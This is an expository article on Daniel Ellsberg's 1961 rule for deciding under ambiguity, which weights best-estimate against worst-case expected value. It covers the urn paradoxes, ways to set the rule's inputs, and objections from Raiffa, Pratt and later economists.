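# Ellsberg's decision rule for ambiguity: blending best-estimate and worst-case expected value

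## The problem the rule was made to solve

Ellsberg's decision rule is meant for situations in which people can estimate probabilities but do not trust their estimates. It scores each option by a weighted average of two figures, its expected value under the decision-maker's best estimate of the probabilities and its lowest expected value under any probabilities that still seem reasonable, and picks the option with the highest score. Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023), an American economist, proposed the rule in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* in 1961, when he worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute serving the US military. He became famous ten years later for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

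The rule came at the end of an argument with the dominant theory of rational choice, and that argument explains most of its design.

### Expected utility and Savage's axioms

The dominant theory was expected utility. A person who follows it describes each available option, called an act, by its payoff in each possible state of the world. For each act, they give every payoff a utility (a number for how good it is), multiply each utility by the probability of getting it, and add up the products. They then choose the act with the largest total. For example, a fair coin toss with a payoff of utility 10 on heads and 2 on tails has an expected utility of 6, so they prefer it to a certain payoff of utility 5.

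The idea of maximizing expected utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. Moscati and Zappia (2024) recount in *Between Worlds* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it in 1944 by proving that anyone whose preferences among gambles with known odds meet a few consistency conditions will prefer the gamble with the highest expected utility. The utilities are derived from those same preferences and scaled so that averaging them reproduces the person's ranking of the gambles. They therefore already reflect any dislike of taking chances, so ordinary caution about known odds cannot explain what Ellsberg found.

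Most decisions in life, unlike bets on a roulette wheel, have no known odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" for measurable chances and "uncertainty" for the rest, which included one-off events, once-and-for-all decisions, and events with no record of frequencies and no way to calculate the odds. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, argue that Knight was separating cases with objective probabilities from cases without them. In their reading, Knight thought that people facing uncertainty still form an estimate and treat it much like any other chance, although writers often credit him with the view that such people have no probabilities in mind at all. The distinction mattered to Knight because firms can insure against risks, so only bearing uncertainty earns a profit.

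In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage built on the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who had proposed inferring people's beliefs from their bets. Ellsberg illustrates the method with a story from the economist George Shackle. Two cricket captains agree to roll a die. Australia bats first if it shows a one, and England bats first otherwise. Shackle held that the only meaningful answer to "who will bat first?" is that we do not know. Ellsberg replies that most people could give a better answer by offering to bet on England at good odds. Anyone who would rather win $10 if England bats first than if Australia does shows that they think England is more likely to bat first.

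Savage proved that if all of a person's choices satisfy a short list of axioms, that person acts as if maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. Such a person treats every uncertainty as a risk, even without statistics on the events, so Knight's distinction between the two makes no difference to their behaviour. Moscati and Zappia stress that Savage meant the axioms as norms that a reasonable person would accept on reflection and want to obey, so careless violations did not count against the theory.

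Some of the axioms are hard to dispute. A person can rank any two acts, and the rankings never form a cycle. They do not choose an act if another gives a better result in every case. Their choice of which event to bet on does not change with the size of the prize. The most important axiom is what Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two acts must not depend on payoffs they share. Suppose two bets pay the same amount if it rains. The choice between them matters only if it stays dry, so the preference should depend only on what they pay in dry weather. Raising the rain payoff from nothing to $100 in both bets should not change the preference.

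### Two urns, then one

In general, Ellsberg found this as plausible as Savage did, but he described choices in which he and many others did not want to follow it.

Imagine two urns. One holds 100 balls, each red or black, in a ratio about which you know nothing. The other holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. You win $100 if a ball drawn at random has the colour you bet on, and nothing otherwise. Asked about either urn alone, people typically do not care which colour they bet on. Asked whether they would rather bet on red from the unknown urn or red from the 50:50 urn, most choose the 50:50 urn, and they choose it again when the colour is black. Write P for the probabilities that such a person supposedly holds:

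P(red, 50:50 urn) > P(red, unknown urn)

P(black, 50:50 urn) > P(black, unknown urn)

Each urn contains only red and black, so its two probabilities add up to 1. Adding the two lines therefore gives 1 > 1, which is a contradiction, so no probabilities for the unknown urn, however strange, are consistent with these choices.

The preference for the known urn is also fairly persistent. People who draw one red and one black ball from the unknown urn become somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but the pattern remains. Many still prefer to bet on red from the known urn when its mix drops to 49 red and 51 black, so they are not just breaking a tie. Ellsberg never let people choose both the urn and the colour, because they could then flip a coin to pick the colour, which would make a bet on the unknown urn an even chance whatever the urn held. Knight had discussed the same comparison and concluded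 that someone ignorant of the ratio would in practice have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg came across the passage only long after he had started asking people, and their answers contradict it.

The more famous problem needs one urn and tests the sure-thing principle directly. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportion. One ball comes out at random. There are four acts, which people compare in pairs, I with II and then III with IV:

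| Act | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown share of 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very commonly prefer act I to act II and act IV to act III. Machina and Siniscalchi give the usual reason, which is that these people choose the act whose probability of winning they know. Act I wins with a probability of exactly one third, while act II could win with any probability from zero to two thirds. Act IV wins with a probability of exactly two thirds, while act III could win with any probability from one third to one.

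Now look for probabilities that would fit. Give $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, so that each act's expected utility is simply its probability of winning. Preferring I to II requires

P(red) > P(black)

and preferring IV to III requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction, because any prize better than nothing gives the same two inequalities. The table also shows where the sure-thing principle fails. Without the yellow column, the choice between III and IV is identical to the choice between I and II. The two pairs differ only in the yellow payoff, which is $0 for both I and II and $100 for both III and IV, and changing that shared payoff reverses the preference.

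### Who gave these answers

According to *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015), Ellsberg put the urn questions to seminar audiences in the late 1950s, mostly faculty members at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern and Yale and colleagues at RAND. He described the conditions as "absolutely nonexperimental" and joked that in purely hypothetical experiments nobody turns out to have a strong colour preference.

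In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais presented Savage with gambles at known odds, and Savage's first answers violated the axioms. After thinking it over, Savage changed his answers and described the change as correcting an error. Zappia argues that Ellsberg accepted the principle behind this response, that a hasty violation of a norm is not evidence against it. To challenge the axioms, Ellsberg needed people who understood them, had seen that their choices conflicted with them, had taken time to think, and still would not change their minds.

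Among the people Ellsberg describes, the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu and the Harvard statistician Robert Schlaifer kept to the axioms, or said they would. When in doubt, such people tended to treat the unknown possibilities as equally likely. Jacob Marschak, an economist, and Norman Dalkey, of RAND, broke the axioms "cheerfully, even with gusto". Howard Raiffa, who taught decision theory at Harvard, was drawn to answers that broke the axioms, felt guilty about it and went back to analysing the problem. Ellsberg lists Savage among those who persisted in their violations, at least "when last tested by me", and adds that he had been reluctant to test him again. Savage never replied in print. Zappia finds only an entry in an annotated bibliography, which calls the 1961 exchange an important line of dissent. When de Finetti raised Ellsberg's claim about him in a 1962 letter, Savage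 did not deny it.

These responses are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. Ellsberg gives no counts, his audiences were tiny and unusual, and he asked the questions while violating the axioms himself. But he claimed that some reasonable people knowingly reject the axioms in these choices, and a few eminent decision theorists are a better sample for testing that than several hundred undergraduates, because no one could suppose that Marschak had misunderstood the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg could already cite a nearly identical experiment by his former teacher John Chipman as evidence of how common the preference is, and later laboratory work has mostly found the same preference.

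### Why the existing rules for ignorance do not help

If people are not maximising expected utility, they might be following one of three well-known rules that theorists had devised for choosing without probabilities. Under minimax, a person chooses the act whose worst payoff is least bad. Under Leonid Hurwicz's rule, a person chooses the act with the highest weighted average of its worst and best payoffs, where the weight expresses pessimism or optimism. Under minimax regret, which Savage put forward in 1951, a person works out how far each act falls short of the best payoff available in each state, and chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.

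Ellsberg rejects all three rules in one paragraph. Every act in the table has a worst payoff of $0 and a best payoff of $100, so someone using the minimax rule is indifferent within each pair, as is someone using Hurwicz's rule with any degree of optimism. The regret rule also leaves each pair tied. Act I has a regret of $100 if the ball is black, and act II has a regret of $100 if it is red. If the ball is yellow, both acts pay the same, so neither has any regret. The figures are the same for III and IV. Nobody who decides by regret could violate the sure-thing principle, because two acts that pay the same in some outcome both have zero regret there.

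A cruder objection is that these rules, applied to this urn, imply indifference between betting on red, which wins one time in three, and betting on "black or yellow", which wins two times in three. No sane person is indifferent between those bets. People respond both to what they know about the urn and to how much they know. The worst and best payoffs reflect neither, so Ellsberg's own rule, adapted from a 1952 proposal by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, uses the worst *expected* value instead.

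### Ambiguity

Ellsberg concluded that a choice involves a third factor besides the value of the payoffs and the likelihood of the events. He called it ambiguity. It depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information" and determines how confident a person is in an estimate of the odds.

Ambiguity lies between complete ignorance and risk. In complete ignorance, a person has no grounds for preferring any probability distribution to any other. Theorists had designed minimax and related rules for this situation. Under risk, a person is willing to base the decision on one definite distribution, and there Ellsberg thought Savage's axioms "unquestionably appropriate". The three-colour urn falls between these cases. Everyone knows that red has a probability of one third, which rules out many distributions. But black could have any probability from zero to two thirds, and there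 is little or no evidence to favour one value in that range.

Ellsberg assumes, for the sake of argument, that people can always weigh the possibilities and arrive at a best estimate, for instance by guessing how the experimenter might have rigged the urn. Ambiguity remains even when the estimate reflects all the evidence about which colour is likelier, because a person can still ask how much that evidence is worth. The answer cannot be built into the probabilities as further evidence, because it does not favour any colour. Savage had noticed this difficulty. In the *Foundations* he concedes that we feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and complains that no available theory makes this notion less vague. Knight had written that action depends on a person's confidence in an opinion as well as on the opinion itself, which is in some tension with his own remark about the urn.

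Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the information is unreliable or of doubtful relevance, and above all when experts disagree. Ellsberg's examples are the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. He contrasts these with coin tosses, roulette and familiar production decisions. He also returns to the cricket match, this time with an American spectator who has never heard of the game. This spectator will probably have no trouble following Savage's axioms when betting on which side bats first, if a die decides it, but may well violate them when forced to bet heavily on England to win.

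Economists now use the term "ambiguity aversion" for the majority's preference for known chances over unknown ones when the best-estimate expected values are equal. In a retrospective fifty years later, Ellsberg said he did not see his subject that way. A minority of the people he asked preferred II to I and III to IV, and he regarded their choices as no less reasonable. They may be asking how good the expected value might plausibly be, while a cautious person asks how bad it might be. Ellsberg notes that a similar rule with a similar rationale would describe them. He built his 1961 rule around the cautious choices because more people made them, and because they were closer to most of the advice he could find on deciding in ambiguous situations.

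## How to compute the rule and set its inputs

To apply Ellsberg's rule, a decision-maker needs two expected values for each act and one weight. The score is

index = ρ × best-estimate expected value + (1 − ρ) × worst-case expected value,

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the person trusts the best estimate. With ρ = 1 the rule is ordinary expected utility, and with ρ = 0 only the worst case counts. The steps are:

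1. List the acts, the states of the world and the utility of each payoff. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding 10 to each leaves the ranking of the acts unchanged.
2. Form the best estimate, a single probability distribution that sums up all the evidence, hunches included.
3. Fix the plausible set, which holds every distribution that the evidence does not confidently rule out.
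4. For each act, compute the expected value on the best estimate and the lowest expected value over the plausible set. Different acts may do worst under different distributions. If the set consists of a few distributions and all the mixtures of them, it is enough to check those few, because a mixture never gives a lower expected value than every one of its ingredients.
5. Choose ρ.
6. Work out each act's index and take the act with the highest.

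### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg applies the rule to the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. He gives $100 a utility of 6 and nothing a utility of 0. Many people see no reason to think black more likely than yellow, or less, so their best estimate of the probability of each colour is 1/3. Their plausible set contains every mix that the description of the urn allows, so the probability of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of black is 2/3 minus that. He sets ρ at 1/4 purely for illustration.

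Act III pays on red or yellow. On the best estimate, it wins two times in three, for an expected value of 4. In the worst case, the urn has no yellow balls and the act wins one time in three, for an expected value of 2. Its index is therefore 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.5.

| Act | Pays on | Best-estimate value | Worst-case value | Index, ρ = 1/4 | Index, ρ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
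| II | black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| III | red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| IV | black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Act I beats act II and act IV beats act III, which matches the majority's choices. The last column shows the values if a sample from the urn supports the best estimate and ρ rises to 3/4. The gap within each pair shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, but the order stays the same, as it does for any ρ below 1. So choosing this way shows only that a person's ρ is less than 1. To learn more, an observer would have to ask how much the person would pay for each bet.

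### A worst case over a smaller set

You can also get the same index by mixing the best estimate with each distribution in the plausible set, giving the best estimate a share ρ and the other distribution a share 1 − ρ. The mixtures form a version of the plausible set shrunk toward the best estimate, and an act's index is its lowest expected value over that shrunken set.

To prove the equivalence, let q be any distribution in the plausible set. Under the mixture, an act's expected value is ρ × (its value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (its value under q). The first term doesn't depend on q, so the total is lowest when q is the act's worst case, and that minimum is the index. Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, uses this equivalence to show that Ellsberg's rule is a special case of maxmin expected utility, the theory in which people rank acts by their worst-case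 expected value alone.

In the urn with ρ = 1/4, the lowest probability of yellow in the shrunken set is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/12. The highest is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 7/12. Black has the same range, which was 0 to 2/3 before shrinking. Act III now does worst when yellow has probability 1/12. It then wins with probability 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, so its expected value is 5/12 × 6 = 2.5, as before. At ρ = 3/4, the range narrows to between 1/4 and 5/12.

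This version also shows why no single set of probabilities fits the choices. A person with ρ = 1/4 values act II as if the probability of black were 1/12, but act III as if it were 7/12. Ellsberg calls this conservatism rather than pessimism, because the person does not expect the worst but only acts as though it were somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies.

### The statistical source

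Ellsberg adapted his rule from a proposal in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952). The proposal is a compromise between two ways of choosing a statistical procedure, such as a formula for estimating an unknown quantity from data. One is to guess a distribution for the unknown quantity from past experience and minimise the average loss under that guess, which can go badly if the guess is wrong. The other, Abraham Wald's minimax approach, is to minimise the maximum expected loss, which makes no use of past experience. Hodges and Lehmann's compromise, the restricted Bayes criterion, is to minimise the average loss under the guess while capping the maximum expected loss at a given amount above the lowest achievable maximum.

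A constructed binomial example shows what such a cap can achieve. A statistician sees 16 tosses of a bent coin and has to estimate its chance of heads. The loss is the squared error, multiplied by 10,000 to make the numbers readable, and the guess is that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose the statistician adds equal numbers of imaginary heads and tails to the record, then reports the share of heads.

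| Imaginary heads added (and as many tails) | Average loss under the guess | Maximum expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6 | 123.5 |
| 1.5 | 94.6 | 110.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |

Adding one of each gives the lowest possible average loss, and adding two of each gives the lowest possible maximum loss. With a cap of 111, the best estimate of this kind adds about 1.5 of each. Compared with adding one of each, this cuts the maximum loss by 10% and raises the average loss by only 2%.

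The statistician can minimise a weighted sum of the average loss and the maximum loss instead of setting a cap. Ellsberg's index is this weighted sum with utilities in place of losses. His main change was to how the worst case is defined. Hodges and Lehmann take the maximum over every possible value of the unknown quantity, while Ellsberg considers only distributions that still seem reasonable. The urn example needs a limit like this because, if the worst case ran over every distribution on the three colours, every act would have a worst-case value of 0 and each pair would tie, as it does under minimax.

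Statisticians have recently returned to the restricted Bayes criterion, which had a reputation for being unworkable. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, quote an earlier judgement that the best procedure is usually "extremely messy", but they show that modern optimisation software finds it efficiently for any guessed distribution. In one of their examples, the task is to estimate a number from a single noisy measurement, given a guess that the number is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The procedure that is best under the guess has no upper limit on its expected loss, because the true number could be far from both values. Giving the worst case a weight of 0.2 limits the maximum expected loss to about 1.67. Ignoring the guess and reporting the raw measurement would give an expected loss of 1 whatever the true number.

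### A floor or a weight

Koenker and Gu restate Hodges and Lehmann's result as saying that a cap on the maximum expected loss is equivalent to the weighted sum, so any cap leads to the same procedure as some weight. In terms of utilities, the cap becomes a floor under the worst-case expected value. Choosing a floor would be a convenient way to choose ρ if the same equivalence held here.

But the equivalence relies on being able to mix procedures, for instance by drawing lots between two of them. Many practical decisions offer a handful of acts that nobody would mix. Here is a constructed example:

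| Act | Best-estimate value | Worst-case value | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10ρ |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 + 3ρ |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the floor is 3. Act A doesn't meet it, and B beats C on the best estimate, so the decision-maker picks B. But Ellsberg's rule doesn't pick B for any value of ρ, because B beats C only if ρ is above 2/3 and beats A only if ρ is below 3/7.

Drawing lots between A and C removes the conflict. A 2/5 chance of A and a 3/5 chance of C gives a best-estimate value of 7 and a worst-case value of at least 3. That is better than B on the best estimate and no worse in the worst case, so a person with a floor of 3 would also drop B.

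Without mixing, a decision-maker has to choose between setting a floor on the worst-case value and giving that value a weight. A floor makes sense when there is a real threshold, such as a loss that would bankrupt a firm. Elsewhere it is crude, because an act with a worst-case value of 2.9 fails a floor of 3 however high its best-estimate value is. If the floor is too high, no act passes. Hodges and Lehmann avoid this problem by measuring their cap on maximum risk from the lowest achievable maximum. Ellsberg used a weight because the people he questioned seemed willing to trade best-estimate value against worst-case value.

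### Choosing the best estimate and the plausible set

In *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), his 1962 doctoral thesis, Ellsberg suggests setting both of these inputs by imagining a decision-maker who gets a different distribution from each expert on a panel. The decision-maker forms the best estimate by combining the forecasts according to how reliable each expert is on this sort of problem and which way each is biased. If three forecasters put the chance that a drug trial succeeds at 20%, 30% and 70%, weighting them equally gives 40%. Track records can justify unequal weights, but someone still has to judge which past problems were of the same sort.

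The same three forecasts suggest a plausible set from 20% to 70%. Ellsberg asks whether the set should be wider than that. When experts disagree so much, there may be possibilities that none of them has considered, which is a reason to go beyond their range. The best estimate can lie anywhere in the set, even at the edge.

Hard evidence can narrow the set of distributions. The description of the urn fixes the probability of red, and a large sample would rule out extreme mixes of black and yellow. The decision-maker must still judge how unlikely a distribution has to look before dropping it. They could keep every distribution that a standard statistical test does not reject at the 5% level, but choosing that level is also a judgement.

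Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, describe a common ready-made set of distributions for an analyst who has a best estimate but isn't fully confident in it. The analyst mixes the estimate with any other distribution, giving the other distribution a fixed weight. A larger weight makes the set wider. This set is easy to specify, but it ignores known information. In the urn, it would let the probability of red differ from its known value of one third.

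Kopylov offers a way to find the set from a person's choices. Suppose the person can choose between two bets now or wait for more information. If they are willing to choose at once, they must think the chosen bet has at least as high an expected value as the other under every belief they might come to hold. If they prefer to wait, they must think the new information could change the ranking. With the urn, a person has no reason to wait before betting on "black or yellow" rather than on red, but may well want to see the contents before choosing between black and red. Kopylov suggests a small charge for waiting, such as ten euro cents, so that people do not put off choices they could already make.

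### Choosing ρ

The most direct way to find ρ is to ask how much best-estimate value a person would give up to improve the worst case. If they would give up at most L to improve the worst case by G, then ρ = G / (L + G).

Ellsberg's two urns can be used to measure a person's ρ. If a win scores 100, a loss scores 0, and any mix is plausible in the unknown urn, a bet on red from that urn has a best-estimate value of 50 and a worst-case value of 0, so its index is 50ρ. A person who still prefers the known urn when 49 of its 100 balls are red shows only that their ρ is below 0.98. To estimate ρ more precisely, the tester can keep replacing red balls with black ones in the known urn until the person no longer cares which urn to use. If that happens at 40 red balls, the person is giving up 10 on the best estimate to gain 40 in the worst case, so ρ is 0.8.

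By the same arithmetic, Ellsberg's illustrative ρ of 1/4 is very cautious. A person with that ρ would rather bet on a known urn with 13 red balls in 100 than on an unknown urn whose best estimate is 50. Some people may be that cautious. Kopylov cites a 1964 experiment by Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson in which the average weight on the worst case was 0.768, which makes ρ about 0.23, although other experiments gave mixed results. These experiments measure how people choose, which doesn't show what ρ they should use.

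How far evidence can settle ρ depends on what ρ represents. Kopylov notes that statisticians treat the weight on the worst case, 1 − ρ, as the amount of error they consider possible in the best estimate. On that reading, a record of how often similar estimates were wrong should guide the choice of ρ. Kopylov instead treats the weight as a measure of how strongly a person reacts to imprecise knowledge, so two people with identical evidence could reasonably choose different values. Ellsberg calls ρ a degree of confidence, which suggests the statisticians' reading, but he also describes the person who uses the rule as conservative, which suggests Kopylov's.

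Often nobody needs an exact value for ρ. As ρ rises, the ranking of any two acts can reverse at most once. In the table with acts A, B and C, A and C tie at ρ = 0.5, so anyone sure that their ρ is well above 0.5 can choose A without estimating it more precisely.

### Counting the same doubt twice

The index can also be written as

best-estimate value − (1 − ρ) × (best-estimate value − worst-case value).

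The rule subtracts a penalty for ambiguity, which is 1 − ρ multiplied by the gap between the best-estimate and worst-case expected values. A lower ρ increases the first factor, and a wider plausible set increases the second. For example, if a person believes an urn of 100 balls holds between 40 and 60 red ones, with a best estimate of 50, and has a ρ of 0.8, the penalty on a bet on red is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The person then learns that whoever inspected the urn was careless. Widening the range to between 30 and 70 doubles the penalty to 4, and so does lowering ρ to 0.6 instead. Doing both raises it to 8, which counts the same new reason for doubt twice.

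Ellsberg treats the size of the set and ρ as separate measures of ambiguity but says they are often inversely correlated. Changing both is reasonable if the doubts are different, for instance if a small sample leaves a wide range and the person also suspects that the whole model is wrong. It is safest to fix the set first, by a stated standard, and then find ρ from trades made with that set in mind, because a value of ρ found with one set does not carry over to another. The person who was indifferent at 40 red balls has a ρ of 0.8 if any mix is plausible, but only 0.5 if the plausible range is 30 to 70.

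### Adding the best case

Ellsberg's index ignores how good an act might plausibly be. Leonid Hurwicz had already suggested a rule that includes this in a short 1951 note on econometrics, which considered a statistician who can exclude some distributions but cannot settle on one. His rule, which he called a generalised Bayes-minimax principle, scores each act by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values over the remaining distributions. When Ellsberg presented an equivalent rule to the Econometric Society in December 1960, Hurwicz told him about the note. Ellsberg replaced the rule in the published article because it had no best estimate or measure of confidence in that estimate, and so treated every distribution in the set as equally reasonable.

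In the thesis he combined the two rules and scored each act by

ρ × best-estimate value + (1 − ρ) × [α × best-case value + (1 − α) × worst-case value],

where the best-case value is the highest expected value over the plausible set and α (alpha) is a second weight from 0 to 1. With α = 0 this is the 1961 rule. Ellsberg added the best case because he had come to think that looking only at unfavourable possibilities was often wrong for many people.

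Ellsberg's example has two urns of 100 balls in ten colours. One holds ten balls of each colour, and the other holds the ten colours in unknown proportions. Offered $1,000 if the ball is *not* green, many people strongly prefer the known urn. He also asks about a prize for drawing green, and reports that the preferences people often state about these urns show that favourable possibilities matter too. If a win scores 1, any mix of colours in the unknown urn is plausible, ρ is 1/2 and α is 1/4, then a bet against green scores 0.9 from the known urn and 0.575 from the unknown one. A bet on green scores 0.1 and 0.175 respectively, so the same person would choose the known urn when a win is likely and the unknown urn when it is unlikely. Under the 1961 rule, a person with any ρ below 1 would prefer the known urn for both bets.

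The second weight, α, can also account for the minority who prefer the ambiguous bets in the three-colour urn, since any α above 1/2 produces that preference. But adding α makes the inputs harder to infer from behaviour. Ellsberg points out that, in that urn, someone with ρ = 1/2 who ignores the best case (α = 0) would bid the same for every bet as someone with no confidence in the best estimate (ρ = 0) and α = 1/4.

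## What the rule costs and how rival rules compare

### Whether the best estimate already covers the bad cases

A follower of Savage would say that the index's worst-case term counts bad possibilities a second time, because the best estimate is already supposed to reflect everything a person knows, including how likely things are to go badly. In his 1961 article, Ellsberg attributed this complaint to an exasperated critic who tells the cautious person to stop "whining about how little you really know".

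The cautious person replies that they know their best estimate rests on little evidence. They would act on it if they were betting pennies, but when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they might reasonably expect to lose. They give the worst case extra weight because, when they can't choose confidently among a range of distributions, this leads them to acts whose expected value depends little on which distribution is right. They say they give up little expected value, judged by their best estimate, in doing so.

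The amount of best-estimate value a person will give up to raise the worst case by one unit depends on ρ. It is at most a third of a unit at ρ = 3/4, but up to three units at Ellsberg's illustrative 1/4. The rule also penalizes an act only when its worst-case expected value is below its best estimate. If an act's expected value ranges from 5 to 50 across the plausible set and the best estimate is 5, the index includes no penalty for that sensitivity.

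The objection is harder to answer over a long run of decisions. If someone's estimates are right on average, they lose on average each time they give up best-estimate value. Ellsberg saw "no obvious basis" for saying that the rule leads to worse results in the long run. He explained in his thesis that he would offer long odds that a long series of bets at known chances would pay off at very nearly the expected rate, but would not offer long odds on any particular rate for a series of ambiguous bets. He had no firm opinion about the average of the ambiguous bets, though he did not expect to do worse than his estimates.

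So the objection works against someone whose record shows their estimates are right on average, but that person should have a ρ close to 1 anyway. Against someone without such a record, the objection assumes what is in dispute. Ellsberg did not consider his defence conclusive either, and mentions that discussions with the economist Thomas Schelling had left him with questions about it.

### Raiffa's coin

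Howard Raiffa argued against the majority's choices in the same issue of the journal, using the three-colour urn and a fair coin. In package A, heads gives you act I (a bet on red) and tails gives you act IV (black or yellow). In package B, heads gives you act II (black) and tails gives you act III (red or yellow). If you prefer I to II and IV to III, you prefer A's bet whichever way the coin lands, so it seems you must prefer A.

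Suppose the ball has already been drawn. If it is red, A wins on heads and B wins on tails. If it is black, A wins on tails and B wins on heads. If it is yellow, both win on tails. Each package therefore has a one-half probability of winning whatever the colour, so there is no reason to prefer either.

With a win worth 6 and ρ = 1/4, both packages have an index of 3, because an even chance of 6 is worth 3 under every plausible distribution. Taken separately, the two bets in A score 2 and 4, an average of 3, while the two in B, acts II and III, score 0.5 and 2.5, an average of 1.5. Tossing a coin between acts II and III therefore produces a gamble worth more than either of them. This is impossible under expected utility, where a mixture is worth the average of its parts. It happens here because act II does worst when the urn has no black balls and act III does worst when it has no yellow ones,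 so each bet hedges the other.

Ellsberg agreed that the packages were identical and said he was indifferent between them, but he rejected the step from the bets to the packages. Raiffa had called A better "by strict dominance", but in the textbook he wrote with Duncan Luce, one act strongly dominates another if people prefer it in every state of nature. Neither package meets that definition, because both offer the same chance whatever the colour. Ellsberg's decisions depended on his probabilities for the payoffs, and a coin can make those definite even when the probabilities of the colours are not.

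This answer is consistent before the coin lands. The statistician John Pratt asked Ellsberg what he would do afterward. Suppose heads commits you to a bet on red from the unknown urn, tails commits you to a bet on black from the same urn, and the coin comes up heads. Since you prefer betting on red from the known urn, wouldn't you pay a dollar to switch to that bet? Ellsberg said he would not. He might pay to switch if some unknown process had assigned him the bet, but not if he knew that a fair coin had chosen between red and black.

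The index cannot give that answer. It depends only on the payoffs and the probabilities of the colours, so it scores the bet on the unknown urn lower however the person got it. To follow Ellsberg here, a person has to remember how they got the bet and let that affect its value, but the 1961 formula has no term for this.

Caution is a mistake when people can choose which colour to bet on, because choosing by coin toss gives them a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Raiffa asked students how much they would pay to bet on a colour of their choice, and typical offers were $35 for the known urn and $5 for the unknown one. When he pointed out that they could choose the colour by tossing a coin, most eventually offered the same for both. Someone who can choose the colour for the unknown urn, but prefers to bet on red from a known urn with 49 red balls in 100, is accepting a 49% chance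 of winning when a 50% chance is available.

Ellsberg accepted this, so his own questions fixed the colour in advance. He guessed that the same students would go back to offering about $5 for a bet on a fixed colour, though Raiffa had not tested this. The hedge is seldom available outside the laboratory, because a risky project rarely comes with a matching bet that pays off exactly when the project fails.

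Ellsberg thought his rule might explain why statisticians hedge by choosing samples at random, even though under expected utility some deliberately chosen sample is always at least as good. Savage conceded that "an ideal subjectivist would not need randomization at all" and looked for the reason in human imperfection and the need to convince other people. Ellsberg suggested that statisticians also randomize because it lets them predict a method's average error confidently, even when they have only vague opinions about the population.

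### Changing course after learning something

A more damaging version of Pratt's question adds news about the ball. The options are acts III (red or yellow) and IV (black or yellow), again with ρ = 1/4. Act IV scores 4 and act III 2.5, so the person chooses IV. Then someone looks at the ball and truthfully reports that it is not yellow. Act III now wins only on red, and act IV only on black.

The person updates every plausible distribution by the ordinary rule of conditional probability. The probability of red is now 1/3 if all 60 of the other balls are black, and 1 if none are. The best estimate is 1/2.

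| Act | Now wins on | Best-estimate value | Worst-case value | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | red | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| IV | black | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

The person now wants act III. If the report had been that the ball was yellow, both acts would have paid 6. So before the report they strictly prefer act IV, even though they would be indifferent after one possible report and prefer act III after the other.

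This can leave them worse off. Suppose they pay a fee of 0.5 to switch to act III when they hear that the ball is not yellow. They end up with 6 on yellow, 5.5 on red and −0.5 on black. Choosing act III at the start would have given them 6, 6 and 0. Ellsberg argued that his rule does not amount to "throwing away utility" because it does not lead people to choose dominated acts. This is true of a single choice but not of this sequence. A person who expects to switch would even pay up to 1.5 to avoid hearing the report, since they value act IV at 4 and act III at only 2.5.

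A different formula would not remove the problem. After the report that the ball is not yellow, acts I and III are both bets on red, and acts II and IV are both bets on black. People who made the majority's choices will regret choosing IV over III if they now prefer red, and I over II if they now prefer black. Indifference would avoid both regrets, but then it is hard to see why they had either preference before the report. They can avoid the problem only by letting the payoff on yellow keep affecting their choice once they know the ball is not yellow.

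In 2009, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used difficulties of this kind to argue against the view that ambiguity aversion is rational. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, replied that the argument can be reversed. If caution about ambiguity is rational, then trouble with decisions over time may be real, and people may have to get used to it. He adds that economists' ideas of belief and learning are shaped so heavily by probability theory that they cannot be used to settle whether some uncertainty falls outside it.

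A person holding act IV can settle on a plan before the report and stick to it. This keeps the act they valued at 4, but once the report arrives they hold a bet they would gladly exchange. They can instead predict their later choice and plan around it, which avoids the fee but can mean refusing free information. Binding plans are easier for an organisation with written procedures than for someone deciding alone.

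Nehring thinks the literature on ambiguity aversion has not shown such choices to be rational. His alternative starts by ranking one act above another only if its expected value is higher under every plausible distribution. Updating each distribution then causes no reversals. In the urn, acts III and IV are unranked both before and after the report. But this leaves many pairs of acts unranked, so a person needs another reason to choose between them.

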